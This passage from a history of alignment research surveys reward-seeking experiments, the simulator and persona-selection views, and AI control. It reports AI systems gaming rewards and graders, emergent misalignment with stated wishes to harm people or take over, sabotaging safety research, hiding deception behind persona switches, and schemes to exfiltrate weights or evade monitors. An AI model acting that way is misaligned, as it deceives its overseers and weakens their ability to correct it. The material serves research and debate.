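Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tests, later checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied. When the documents set users against developers and left the grader out, the models' choices changed much less over training. Reward hacking had an even larger effect. Beliefs about the grader shifted the behaviour of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points for a version that other researchers had trained to cheat.

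The researchers used training to give the model the beliefs because models often recognise a test when the prompt describes the grader. GPT-5.5 treated such a prompt as a test and sided with the user. However, the training documents had side effects. At the early checkpoint, both sets made the model break its promise much less often than before, perhaps because they kept mentioning honesty. The o3 checkpoints also had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the model that OpenAI released.

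This result does not meet the conditions Turner set in December 2025 for proving him wrong, because no model in the promise test interfered with the reward signal. But it is hard to explain if training leaves only fixed habits. The two copies had been through the same reinforcement learning but acted differently because they believed different things about the grader. The late checkpoint had at least learned a habit of working out what the grader rewards.

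Shard theory is compatible with such a habit, because Turner had already accepted that pre-training may give a model thoughts about reward, which reinforcement learning can then strengthen. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in some kinds of situations but not others, which is how Turner and Pope described shards. But the theory would have fitted the opposite result equally well, so the experiment is better evidence about o3's training than about whether shard theory is right.

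The test also doesn't show why a model would follow the grader. A model might value approval for its own sake or seek it to keep its developers from changing its other goals, and the test counts both as reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives similar to a desire for reward are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

### What survived of the theory

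The steering method spread furthest. Anthropic's researchers found an internal feature that represents the Golden Gate Bridge, and in May 2024 the company used it to release a version of Claude that kept bringing up the bridge. Turner took this as confirmation of his 60% forecast and complained that researchers cited his two papers too seldom. The forecast was good, but Anthropic found its feature by a different technique, and several groups had steered language models before or alongside him, so the demonstration alone does not show that Anthropic got the idea from Turner. Shared researchers are a clearer link. Hubinger worked on the Llama 2 paper, and Monte MacDiarmid, who helped write both of Turner's steering papers, moved to Anthropic, where he led research on how learning to cheat for reward can make a model misbehave more widely. Turner later joined Google DeepMind.

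Højmark and colleagues cite Turner's essay on reward for a narrower point than its title suggests, that a model can reliably earn high reward without any internal concept of reward. They do not count such a model as a reward-seeker. They also do not adopt Turner's prediction about what trained models will want, and they expect reward-seeking to increase as companies do more reinforcement learning.

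The theory itself is less evident. Even Mini and colleagues wrote of "context-dependent goals" in their paper, though Turner had written of shards in his forum post about the same experiments. Pope still had larger hopes in his 2023 AXRP interview. He thought the best way to align an AI was to have it form values by the same process as people do, since copying the process might reproduce features that copying only the result would miss. No experiment described here has tested that idea.

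Turner still supports the theory, and on his website he describes the maze results as strong evidence that AI systems learn a mixture of goals that different situations activate. That is a broad conclusion to draw from networks trained only to move a mouse through a maze to cheese. Researchers who later returned to the same maze network still considered it an open question how to define a shard in terms of what happens inside a network.

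## 2023–2026: From simulators to the personas of AI assistants

"Simulators" described base models, but most people use only assistants. Readers therefore wanted to know what post-training turns a simulator into. It might still be a simulator, but one that now predicts what one particular character would say, or the rewards might have turned it into an agent with its own aims.

### Reward training as Bayesian updating

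A mathematical argument for the first possibility predates janus's "Simulators" by more than three months. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, first submitted in May 2022) examined the usual method of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers penalise a model for moving away from the base model it started as.

Let π₀(x) be the probability that the base model writes a text x, π(x) the probability that the model in training writes it, and r(x) the reward. Training then tries to maximise the average, over texts the model writes, of

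r(x) − β log[π(x)/π₀(x)]

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the best strategy is to write only the text with the highest reward. One model that earned a reward for any text containing "Paris" ended up repeating the word as often as it could, although a single mention would have earned the same reward.

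With the penalty, the optimum is

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reason is that the quantity to maximise equals β log Z minus β times the divergence of π from π*. The first part never changes, and the second is zero only when π = π*.

This has the same form as Bayes' rule. The base model supplies the prior probabilities, the reward acts as evidence, and Z rescales the result. Suppose a base model would answer a certain question rudely 70% of the time, dully 25% of the time and helpfully 5% of the time:

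| Reply | Reward | Base model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude | 0 | 70% | 40% | 13% | under 0.1% |
| Dull | 1 | 25% | 39% | 35% | under 0.1% |
| Helpful | 2 | 5% | 21% | 52% | over 99.9% |

If post-training did only this, an assistant would still be a predictor, one given evidence about what sort of text it was continuing. But as the last column shows, the result can look nothing like the base model when the penalty is weak, because the "evidence" overwhelms the prior.

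Real training also departs from the formula. Developers stop well before the optimum, and a network may be unable to represent it. One forum commenter pointed out that a well-tuned algorithm doesn't need the penalty, because it already limits how much the model changes at each step. Without the penalty, the formula no longer describes the goal of training. The formula also assumes that the model writes the whole text. An agent that uses a search engine or talks to a person keeps receiving text from outside, and its developers usually want the best next action rather than a realistic spread of actions.

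Even if training reached the optimum, the formula would give only the probability of each text, not the character's reason for writing it. A helpful character and one who pretends to be helpful write the same replies while the pretence lasts, so the reward favours both.

Readers of the forum version, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, disagreed about whether staying close to the base model is valuable in itself. One thought it was a shortcut, and that developers who want varied answers should reward variety directly. Another replied that people may never be able to reliably reward something as difficult as telling the truth, in which case staying close to existing text limits the damage from bad rewards. The first reader wanted developers to build a good decision-maker and the second wanted a good predictor, a choice that the mathematics cannot settle.

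### What academics kept and dropped

Jacob Andreas of MIT presented a similar idea to language researchers in December 2022. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) claimed that a model predicting the next word sometimes infers roughly what the writer believes, wants and intends, and that this inference shapes what the model writes.

Andreas illustrated both claims with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and the rest believe everything in both sets, even where they conflict. Each article lists ten statements by a single unnamed author. He trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles. Of the articles it then wrote, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. A probe applied partway through an article could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy. Although the network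 as a whole has no consistent beliefs, 89% of what it wrote fitted the first kind of author when Andreas set its starting state to the average for that kind.

Full-sized models show a weaker version of this. On questions that invite popular misconceptions, one group of researchers raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58% by attributing the answers to a careful "Professor Smith". A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered that share to under 20%.

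Andreas draws on philosophy of language and on experiments dating back to 2017, and does not cite janus, so he may well have reached the idea independently. Later researchers often cite both.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues explicitly build on janus's work in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They accept janus's thesis that a predictor can simulate agents with any goals, and ask how people could use a powerful predictor safely if nobody solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. But they reject the common idea that a model simulates only one author at a time, because what people write depends on what is happening around them. A good model therefore has to predict the wider world, along with the process by which text gets from the world into the training data. They compare this process to the camera in the vault.

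On this view, a prompt tells the model only what has been observed, and the model infers the rest. If a prompt mentions that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model that knows little about him may infer that he went home to his family. A model that knows he grew up there may instead infer that there was an earthquake. A better model can therefore draw a completely different conclusion from the same prompt. Hubinger and his colleagues worried most that a model might predict the output of another AI without anyone realising. If the most likely author of a brilliant paper from the future is a malicious AI, a good predictor will write what that AI would write. They were unsure whether models still count as predictors after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

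Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) brought the simulator view to a general scientific audience with *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, published in *Nature*. They credit janus with the idea that a chatbot maintains many possible characters at once and narrows them down as the conversation goes on. They leave out janus's forecasts about very capable AI and focus on how to describe chatbots without treating them as people.

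They use the game of twenty questions as an example. A chatbot that claims to have thought of an object need not have chosen one. If the player gives up, asks for the answer and then has the software generate that reply again, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers equally well. (As the paper notes, a model that can make private notes could commit to an object in advance.)

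Shanahan and colleagues also use role play to distinguish three kinds of falsehood. A model that is making things up gives a different answer each time. One playing an honest but misinformed character repeats the same mistake, as when a model trained before the 2022 World Cup names France as champions. A model playing a deceiver may also repeat a falsehood, but what it says depends on who is asking. For example, a model playing a dishonest car dealer will lie about a car's age only to a buyer who doesn't know it, so a tester can catch the lie by posing as one buyer who knows the age and another who doesn't.

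They hold that the underlying simulator has no beliefs or goals. This claim is stronger than their examples show. They limit it to base models and concede that after reinforcement learning the distinction between simulator and character "may start to break down". They also warn that a chatbot playing a character bent on survival, with access to email or a bank account, can do as much harm as if it really wanted to survive.

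By 2025 some writers were asking who the Assistant was supposed to be. In 2021 Anthropic researchers had turned a base model into a simple assistant by showing it fourteen sample conversations with a helpful AI. Nostalgebraist, the forum user who had come to accept the simulator view, argued in an essay called "the void" that such prompts made the model play a kind of AI that did not yet exist. Because the prompts specified little about this AI except its manners, the essay argued, the model had to fill in the rest from other text about AI, including alignment researchers' own stories about AI that turns on people.

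### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who all work at Anthropic, named this line of thought and collected the evidence for it in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They claim no originality, and cite janus, Andreas, Hubinger, Shanahan and nostalgebraist, among others. Hubinger also commented on their draft, and he and his colleagues had thanked Marks, among others, in 2023.

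Their theory is that a model learns during pre-training to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training then refines one of these, the Assistant, which is the persona users mostly interact with. Marks and colleagues think it is reasonable to discuss the Assistant's beliefs and goals, as one would discuss Hamlet's, whatever is true of the network that produces it.

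According to the theory, training the Assistant on an answer to a prompt should make it more like the sort of character who would give that answer.

This would explain emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They trained models to write code with security flaws for users without mentioning the flaws. The models then sometimes said in unrelated conversations that they wanted to harm people or take over the world. In a similar experiment, a model trained to use archaic bird names began to answer as if it were the nineteenth century, and said that the United States had 38 states.

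Here is how the reasoning might go, with invented numbers. Suppose a model starts out 90% sure that the Assistant is conscientious, and gives a 9% chance that it is careless and 1% that it is malicious. When a user asks for ordinary code, the conscientious character writes insecure code 2% of the time, the careless one 30% and the malicious one 60%. After one insecure answer, Bayes' rule gives a probability of malice of

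(0.01 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.09 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.6) ≈ 12%

Now suppose the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, and that each character would supply it 95% of the time. The answer is then no evidence about which character is speaking, and the probabilities stay where they were:

| The Assistant is | At first | After one insecure answer | After five | After five, if the user asked for them |
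|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 90% | 35% | about 0% | 90% |
| Careless | 9% | 53% | 22% | 9% |
| Malicious | 1% | 12% | 78% | 1% |

Researchers have found the effect in the last column. When they changed the prompts to request insecure code but kept the answers the same, a technique called inoculation prompting, models no longer became broadly misaligned. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account for general readers, describes a similar result with Claude. Training it to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, but not when the training prompts explicitly asked it to cheat. Anthropic compares this to the difference between learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

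One forum critic objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are just bad at security, so if the models had stayed harmless, supporters could have said that the training had taught them to play a poor programmer. The objection is fair, because with the invented numbers, carelessness is the best explanation after one example. But malice has also become twelve times as likely. Supporters answered that the theory predicts more malicious answers than the original model gave, not that most answers will be malicious. They added that many of the training examples look deliberately insecure. By one estimate, about a sixth of the examples give every user of a computer full access to a file for no reason. The critic still wanted predictions made in advance, but conceded that the result with bird names was harder to explain away.

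### Evidence from inside the network

The theory also implies that a model should represent the Assistant with the same internal features it uses for other characters. Researchers look for these with sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's activations into features that are each active only occasionally.

Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used this method in 2025 to study versions of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after narrow training. They found a "toxic persona" feature that was more active than before that training. Strengthening it made the misbehaviour worse, and suppressing it reduced it. In pre-training documents, the feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. These results are some of the best evidence for the theory because they connect the new behaviour to a type of character the model had already learned and show that the feature affects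 behaviour.

Also in 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues found steering vectors for traits such as evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. A model's activations shifted along these "persona vectors" both when a prompt called for a trait and when training instilled it, which suggests that prompts and training act partly through the same mechanism. Christina Lu and colleagues compared how models represent many personas and found an "Assistant Axis", with the Assistant near one end, close to helpful professionals. Pushing a model towards the other end made it seem to lose its identity as an AI. Emotional conversations could also move it in that direction, and its behaviour became less like the Assistant's. The axis already existed in the base models, where it seemed to represent helpful kinds of human character.

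The theory also suggests that developers can intervene before post-training, by changing the stories about AI that the Assistant borrows from. In 2026 Cameron Tice and colleagues gave models extra pre-training text about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI, and found that the first kind produced better-behaved assistants and the second kind worse-behaved ones. The experiment tested a prediction of the theory, rather than using the theory to explain a surprising result afterward.

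Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence may be biased, because features left over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features that post-training creates. Researchers would then mostly find the leftover features, which support the theory.

The theory already affects how Anthropic thinks about training. Suppose a company wants its assistant to keep certain instructions secret. It could train the assistant to say that it doesn't know of any, or to say that it can't discuss them. The first option rewards a lie and so, on this theory, makes the Assistant more likely to lie in general. Anthropic also regards the constitution it wrote for Claude partly as a description of a new kind of character, one not found in existing fiction.

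### Is there anything behind the Assistant?

If the Assistant is the only part of the system with goals, developers can make the system safe by giving the Assistant good ones. That may not be enough if the network has goals of its own, because a well-meaning Assistant may be hiding them.

A popular image of the second possibility is the shoggoth, a shapeless monster from horror fiction. According to the RLHF Book's *Shoggoths*, the Twitter user TetraspaceWest drew GPT-3 in December 2022 as a shoggoth holding up a small smiling mask. The monster represents the network, and the mask represents the Assistant. Marks and colleagues contrast this with a view of the network as an operating system, which runs the Assistant and has no more purpose of its own than the laws of physics.

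They also describe several views in between. In one, the network has a simple mechanism for choosing which persona to use. Suppose one persona, Alice, knows about events up to 2025, while another, Bob, knows about events only up to 2020, and developers train the model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, the system as a whole is deceptive even though neither persona lies. One reader proposed building a probe that detects the lying Alice and checking whether it also detects the switch. If it doesn't, an audit that checks only whether the Assistant is dishonest could miss this kind of deception.

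The model might instead simulate a whole story that turns out badly. The Assistant might be sincere early in the story and corrupt later, without having planned to change.

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to think that the Assistant accounts for most goal-directed behaviour. First, post-training may mainly bring out abilities the model already has. Second, training can more easily adapt existing machinery for simulating people than build a new kind of agent, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb into wings and flippers. The first reason is in doubt because, although one study found that models struggled to learn unfamiliar ciphers in post-training, another found that small models learned to solve hard chess puzzles apparently from scratch.

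Their own experiments provide mixed evidence. In one, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual formatting of a conversation. It continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, as a base model might, rather than writing a poem. That is hard to reconcile with a hidden agent that pursues its goals everywhere.

The other experiment used a coin toss. In an unfinished message that stopped just before the result, the user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it would get a dice problem, a task it liked, if the coin came up heads, and a harmful task if it came up tails. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants it tended to favour the outcome with the more pleasant task, while its base model stayed close to 50%. This matters because the model was writing the user's words, and the Assistant's preferences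 should not affect the result of the user's coin toss.

Marks and colleagues take the result as evidence against the strictest version of the operating system view, in which a post-trained model is still purely a predictor. The network could have preferences of its own, the Assistant's traits could carry over into whatever else the model writes, or the model could have learned to expect stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

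The theory's defenders have similar freedom in explaining the odd mistakes models make. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, worked out internally that it was, answered "No", then corrected itself, which few human characters would do. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent Assistant and failed, like an actor given contradictory stage directions. That may be right, but if every inhuman mistake is treated as a failed portrayal, no such mistake can be evidence against the theory. Critics had made the same complaint about the simulator view.

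### Tests since March 2026

Several recent studies compare base models with their post-trained versions. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), probes for emotion worked equally well on both, as expected if the theory is right that pre-training creates these representations and post-training only adjusts them. This result fits the first claim well but provides little evidence about whether the network also has other goals.

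Other results suggest that the Assistant has become more than one character among many, whereas the original simulator view gave no character a special status. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that post-trained models can recognise when they are producing their own text, while base models cannot. *Many Are My Names* (2026) compares two ways of getting an assistant to speak as someone else. Many of the features associated with the Assistant remain active when it plays a role in conversation, but few do when it writes a story about the same character. The pattern appeared in two families of models. In conversation, then, the Assistant seems to be playing the character rather than being replaced by it.

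Nobody knows yet how much this account changes with heavier reinforcement learning. AlphaZero learned superhuman chess from rewards alone, so training can create goal-directed behaviour without personas. Companies substantially increased the scale of post-training during 2025. Marks and colleagues did not notice their theory becoming less useful that year, but they did not measure this, and they think it plausible that the theory will weaken.

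*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made models less sensitive to instructions to adopt a persona. This helps when an unsuitable persona would spoil a mathematical answer, but it can make models worse at playing a role when a user wants one. Mixing different personas into the training reduced the problem. Scores for staying in character were 11.4% higher than with ordinary training, and scores for steady performance on mathematics were 21.2% higher. The loss of flexibility was therefore partly a result of how the developers trained the models. This loss could mean that the Assistant had become more dominant, or that the models were relying less on personas.

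The experiment on o3, in which later checkpoints increasingly did whatever they believed the grader rewarded, is similarly hard to interpret. The behavior could come from a character who is eager to please examiners, or from a network that pursues reward independently of the Assistant character.

OpenAI has shown that reinforcement learning can also improve a model's character. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic situations. The models improved on dozens of tests, including in areas the training had not covered, and kept much of the improvement when users tried to undermine it. The researchers connect their approach to the findings on emergent misalignment, reasoning that if bad traits spread from one area to others, good ones might too.

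Values trained in one setting do not always carry over to others. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* examined why earlier Claude models had misbehaved in tests where they worked as agents with tools. Almost all of their alignment training had taken place in ordinary chat. When researchers repeated a smaller version of that training on a smaller model, misbehaviour in the agent tests fell only slightly and soon stopped falling. If a single Assistant persona carried its values into every setting, chat training should have helped more. The model may instead have learned a good persona for chat and a different one for agent tasks, in which case developers need to know how many personas they are training.

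Some critics expect the Assistant itself to change, which would not require a hidden agent. In their view, long training on difficult tasks gradually distorts the Assistant's idea of honesty, or turns useful habits such as gathering resources into goals, until the Assistant no longer resembles any character in the training text. The comparison with forelimbs is consistent with this, since a bat's wing looks very little like the limb it evolved from.

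*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which credits janus with the idea that pre-training teaches models to simulate personas, raises the related worry that post-training may assemble the Assistant from fragments of many people's writing, giving it a patchwork of values that nobody chose. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that even a convincingly human persona would not develop into a superintelligence the way a human would, so it would not arrive at the same values. This objection does not depend on there being a monster behind the mask, and evidence that today's Assistant resembles a decent person does little to answer it.

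## 2023–2026: AI control, from an argument in posts to institutional programmes

Researchers cannot yet reliably tell whether an assistant that behaves well has good values or is waiting for a chance to misbehave. AI control aims to keep people safe in either case.

Buck Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research developed the idea in 2023. They were mainly worried about scheming, in which an AI hides its aims and acts to maximise its chance of eventually seizing power. A scheming AI is much like the influence-seeking systems in Christiano's 2019 story.

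### From a conversation to a paper

Shlegeris and Greenblatt, in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (2026), trace AI control to a meeting with Ajeya Cotra, who had co-written the report on eliciting latent knowledge. For years Shlegeris had given talks on what a company should do if it had to align powerful AI right away. Cotra suggested spending the last 20 minutes of the meeting on that question, and Greenblatt then worked on it for a couple of months. They noticed that almost every promising method they could clearly describe either stopped an AI from doing something harmful or detected the attempt, and neither approach requires the AI to have good intentions.

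They published one part of the argument early, in *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models*. They claimed there that the only reasonably cautious way to rule out scheming was to show that a model was not capable enough for it, and described this as background to research the team was still writing up. That research appeared in December 2023 as *AI Control*, a paper by Greenblatt, Shlegeris, Kshitij Sachan and Fabien Roger. *AI Control* reported that, in a simple programming setting, some safety measures made a possibly scheming model much safer without making it much less useful. The full argument followed on LessWrong on 24 January 2024. Unlike Turner and janus, Shlegeris and Greenblatt had experimental results before they made their main case.

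Christiano influenced them directly. Shlegeris says they learned a lot from the archive of Christiano's blog, although Greenblatt suspects that talking to Christiano helped more. The early post also thanks Christiano.

They had planned to publish the paper and some posts, dissolve Redwood and join AI companies, where they expected to be most useful in putting control into practice. They eventually decided to keep Redwood going, but Roger left for Anthropic.

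### What a developer would have to show

Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* describes alignment and control as two lines of defence. A scheming AI causes a catastrophe only if both fail:

P(catastrophe from scheming) = P(AI is scheming) × P(it succeeds, if it is scheming)

Alignment lowers the chance that an AI is scheming, and control lowers the chance that it would succeed if it were. If those chances are 20% and 50%, the risk is 10%. Safeguards that cut the chance of success to 10% would reduce the risk to 2%, even if nobody learned anything about the AI's motives.

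Companies with good security already think this way about their staff. They cannot be sure that no employee is working for a rival, so they try to limit the damage a disloyal employee could do.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt argue that control is also easier to verify because it depends on a model's abilities rather than its goals. Developers must still make sure the model isn't hiding its abilities.

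Under their proposal, a developer first decides which of its models could be scheming. It must then show that an unacceptable outcome is very unlikely even if all those models are scheming and follow the best strategy they can find. For example, it might have to show that the models could not copy their own parameters to computers outside the company. To test this, a team of people looks for the most damaging things the models could do.

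In the AXRP podcast episode *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (2024), Daniel Filan asked how such a team could match an AI that might be smarter than its members. Greenblatt and Shlegeris answered that the team knows more about the safeguards and can keep trying after a failure, while an AI that fails may get caught. They conceded that this advantage would shrink if AIs could think for long periods in ways people can't read. Greenblatt put the chance of much less readable reasoning at about 60%. Reports on recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that reasoning is becoming less readable.

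Even if tests put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming AI below 1%, Redwood Research would estimate it at 5% to 20%, because the tests might be flawed.

Control also succeeds if the developer catches an AI before it causes a catastrophe. Shlegeris and Greenblatt hope that clear evidence of scheming would persuade companies to stop using the AI until someone has a credible solution.

### Why only early systems

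Alignment researchers had long discussed "boxing", or isolating an AI so that it can do very little. Greenblatt told Filan that control could in a sense be called boxing, but that the word suggests an extremely powerful system under extreme restrictions. He and Shlegeris had in mind AIs of roughly human ability with enough freedom to do a great deal of work.

They do not expect control to work on AI far beyond human ability. Control relies on people and weaker AI systems to check what the strongest systems do, and these checks fail once the gap in ability is too large. Safety must then depend on alignment or something else.

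They think control can cover the period before then, in which AI systems first become able to reduce the risk from their successors, for instance by doing safety research. In 2024 they expected control to need no fundamental breakthroughs, and thought it would be much more tractable than alignment for reducing the risk from scheming over the next eight years.

### Does control address the wrong failure?

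In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (January 2025), John Wentworth called estimates of a 2% to 20% chance that early AI would scheme successfully "pretty sensible". But he thought most of the danger came from other sources.

In the path to disaster that Wentworth considers typical, a company asks an early AI how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Nobody can safely test the answer, so the company believes it, builds the superintelligence and loses control of it. The early AI never intends to deceive anyone. In one variation, researchers correctly conclude that the AI isn't scheming and wrongly take this as a sign that its research is sound. He also doubted that methods developed for early AI would carry over to later systems.

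One commenter suggested testing these AIs on problems whose answers people can check. The reply was that an AI could make real breakthroughs in other fields and still produce slop about alignment, because when evaluators cannot check an answer, training rewards whatever appeals to them.

Shlegeris thought Wentworth had described the limitations of control reasonably but had not shown that control should get less than, say, 20% of safety research effort. He thought stopping early AIs from escaping or sabotaging research was clearly worthwhile, and put the burden of proof on people who would ignore these dangers. He added that control includes getting useful research out of a scheming AI, though Redwood had mostly studied sudden catastrophes because they were simpler. Eight months later Wentworth wrote that the two had identified their disagreement but not debated it. Wentworth expects scheming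 by early AI to be unlikely or relatively easy to fix, and Shlegeris does not.

Another commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* put numbers on Wentworth's model, with a 10% risk of disaster from early AI and a 99% risk from superintelligence. The commenter also assumed that a billion dollars spent on either problem adds 1 to the log-odds of surviving that stage. With natural logarithms, this multiplies the odds by about 2.7:

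| Spending | Survive early AI | Survive superintelligence | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| $1 billion on control | 96.1% | 1% | 0.96% |
| $1 billion on alignment | 90% | 2.7% | 2.4% |

The commenter concluded that both fields deserve billions. But on these figures, the first billion spent on alignment does about 25 times as much good as the first billion spent on control, which supports Wentworth's priorities. Control could be as good a use of money only if progress on it cost far less. Redwood thinks control is more tractable but has not claimed an advantage of that size.

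Another reader pointed out that people who want useful work from slightly superhuman AI may have to solve both slop and scheming, even if slop is five or ten times as important.

### An excuse to keep going?

The 2024 dialogue *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?* raised a different worry. Greenblatt's critic expected companies to use controlled AI to build stronger AI, leaving less time to solve alignment. The critic also distrusted any plan to build powerful systems first and decide later what to do with them. Greenblatt agreed that developers need a plan in advance, and guessed that restricting the growth of AI immediately would be better, if feasible. He did not think preventing an AI from escaping would obviously speed up AI progress, but he accepted that research which simply makes AI more useful is less valuable because of this risk.

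Greenblatt himself feared that companies would confuse control with alignment. People can relax around an aligned AI, but a controlled one is safe only while they stay vigilant. Redwood chose the word "control" partly because it suggests the need for vigilance.

Some readers of Wentworth's post wanted supporters of control to also call for a pause in the development of superintelligence. They argued that without a pause, everyone would use the controlled AIs and alignment research would not catch up. Defenders answered that the same objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options, and that Redwood had never presented control as a complete plan. Redwood's 2024 post had warned companies to be very wary of building wildly superintelligent AI. This is a fair defence of Redwood, but a company could still adopt its control methods and ignore its warning.

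In March 2025 Jan Kulveit, who had also criticised the simulator view, argued in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* that control might prevent the accidents that would make people act. He compared it to a dam that holds back the floods expected every ten years. People feel safe and build houses by the river, so a flood that comes once in fifty years does more damage. He noted that aviation became safe partly because fatal accidents forced governments to regulate it.

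A defender of control replied that an AI seeking power would probably avoid obvious damage until it had a good chance of winning. If it sabotaged research inside a company, either the company would catch it or nobody would. Kulveit doubted that a company would shut down its AI after catching it, and expected a bland announcement that the safety systems had worked.

Redwood has prepared for this possibility. Its *Reading List* includes a 2024 post by Shlegeris on whether catching an AI trying to escape would convince developers to slow down, and a 2025 post on what to do if developers will not shut such an AI down. Kulveit's objection is strongest if companies can keep such incidents secret. Requiring companies to disclose them would give the public much of the warning that an accident would.

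### What developers might owe the AI

Control involves questioning AIs repeatedly, recording what they do and testing them under false pretences. Filan asked Shlegeris and Greenblatt whether this made them "the baddies".

Shlegeris replied that he assumes the worst about AIs only as a method, and his best guess is that they will deserve trust. He also proposed that a company could pay an AI by promising it some of the company's shares, then handing them over in about ten years if the records showed by then that the AI had never tried to cause serious harm. Greenblatt would explain the situation to the AI and ask whether it accepts the terms. He thought most AIs would probably have no lasting preferences about their work. In that case, their welfare could still matter, but the comparison with slavery would not fit.

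They argued that an AI able to scheme has enough control over its words to say that it objects. A network might also contain something that suffers but cannot affect what the network writes. Greenblatt called this a serious ethical problem, but one that other approaches to safety also face. He thought continuing to use an AI would be much harder to justify after discovering that its aims conflict with people's.

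Asking AIs for consent probably would not settle the matter. An AI that could object might still agree to work, for example if it were scheming to gain influence. In his 2024 dialogue, Greenblatt also suggested training AIs not to argue against safety measures and having a separate welfare department ask about their preferences. This training could make it harder to tell whether an AI's "yes" was sincere or learned.

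In the comments on Wentworth's post, one reader feared "a vast surveillance and enslavement apparatus" and would accept some moral horror only if it would save the world. The reply was that control frustrates little besides an AI's desire to take over. Shlegeris told Filan that humanity's current approach to AI rights was unacceptably sloppy, with perhaps a couple of percent chance of something drastically worse than factory farming.

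### Governments, funders and companies

The British government's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, has adopted control most openly. In 2025 Shlegeris and four others published a sketch of a safety case for control. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In *Sub Team Lead*, a 2026 job advertisement, the institute lists such safety cases among the earlier work from which its Control Red Team grew.

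The AI Security Institute's plans already included control by May 2025, when the trade association techUK (2025) summarised the institute's new research agenda. In *Our Research Agenda*, the institute called for any system that could cause a catastrophe to be adequately controlled, sufficiently aligned or both. It was also hiring for separate control and alignment teams that spring. In *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, it explained that more capable systems will need alignment because control does not reliably work past a certain level of ability, a limit Redwood had also described in 2024.

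The institute also leads the Alignment Project, a research fund whose partners include its Canadian counterpart, Amazon and Anthropic. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* described the fund's subject as AI behaviour and control. In *Empirical Investigations Into AI Monitoring and Red Teaming*, the fund justifies control research by saying that current alignment methods cannot guarantee safe behaviour. The AI Security Institute announced that the fund had chosen 60 projects and raised £27 million by 19 February 2026. This money pays for alignment research as well as control research.

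In September 2026 the institute was still recruiting for the Control Red Team. It told applicants that it could directly influence control measures through its partnerships and inform policy through its place in government.

Redwood Research says that AI companies have built on its work. OpenAI's position is less clear. In March 2025 a commenter on Kulveit's post pointed out that OpenAI, in its statement of safety principles, had reserved the right to deploy AI in constrained environments or only to trusted users. The commenter took this to cover models that OpenAI knows to be misaligned, but admitted that most readers would think it referred to misuse by people, so the passage does not show that OpenAI had adopted control.

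Academic papers also cite the 2023 paper. For example, *Out of Control* (2025) argues that alignment needs formal control theory, the mathematics engineers use to keep machines stable.

The term "AI control" has spread more reliably than the distinction behind it. In 2026 Shlegeris and Greenblatt complained that many safety researchers still did not distinguish preventing misalignment from staying safe despite it.

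## 2023–2025: The theory of gradual disempowerment

Alignment and control both deal with AI systems that might act against the wishes of the people who run them. In January 2025 six researchers argued that humanity could lose its influence over the future even if no AI system ever acted that way. In the process they called gradual disempowerment, people lose their say in the economy, culture and government little by little as AI takes over the work they used to do there. One of the six, Jan Kulveit, criticised AI control in March 2025 for preventing the accidents that might make people act.

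By then the idea of a slow catastrophe had begun to move from forum posts into academic papers. Two earlier papers described such a catastrophe without citing Christiano's 2019 post.

### Two earlier papers

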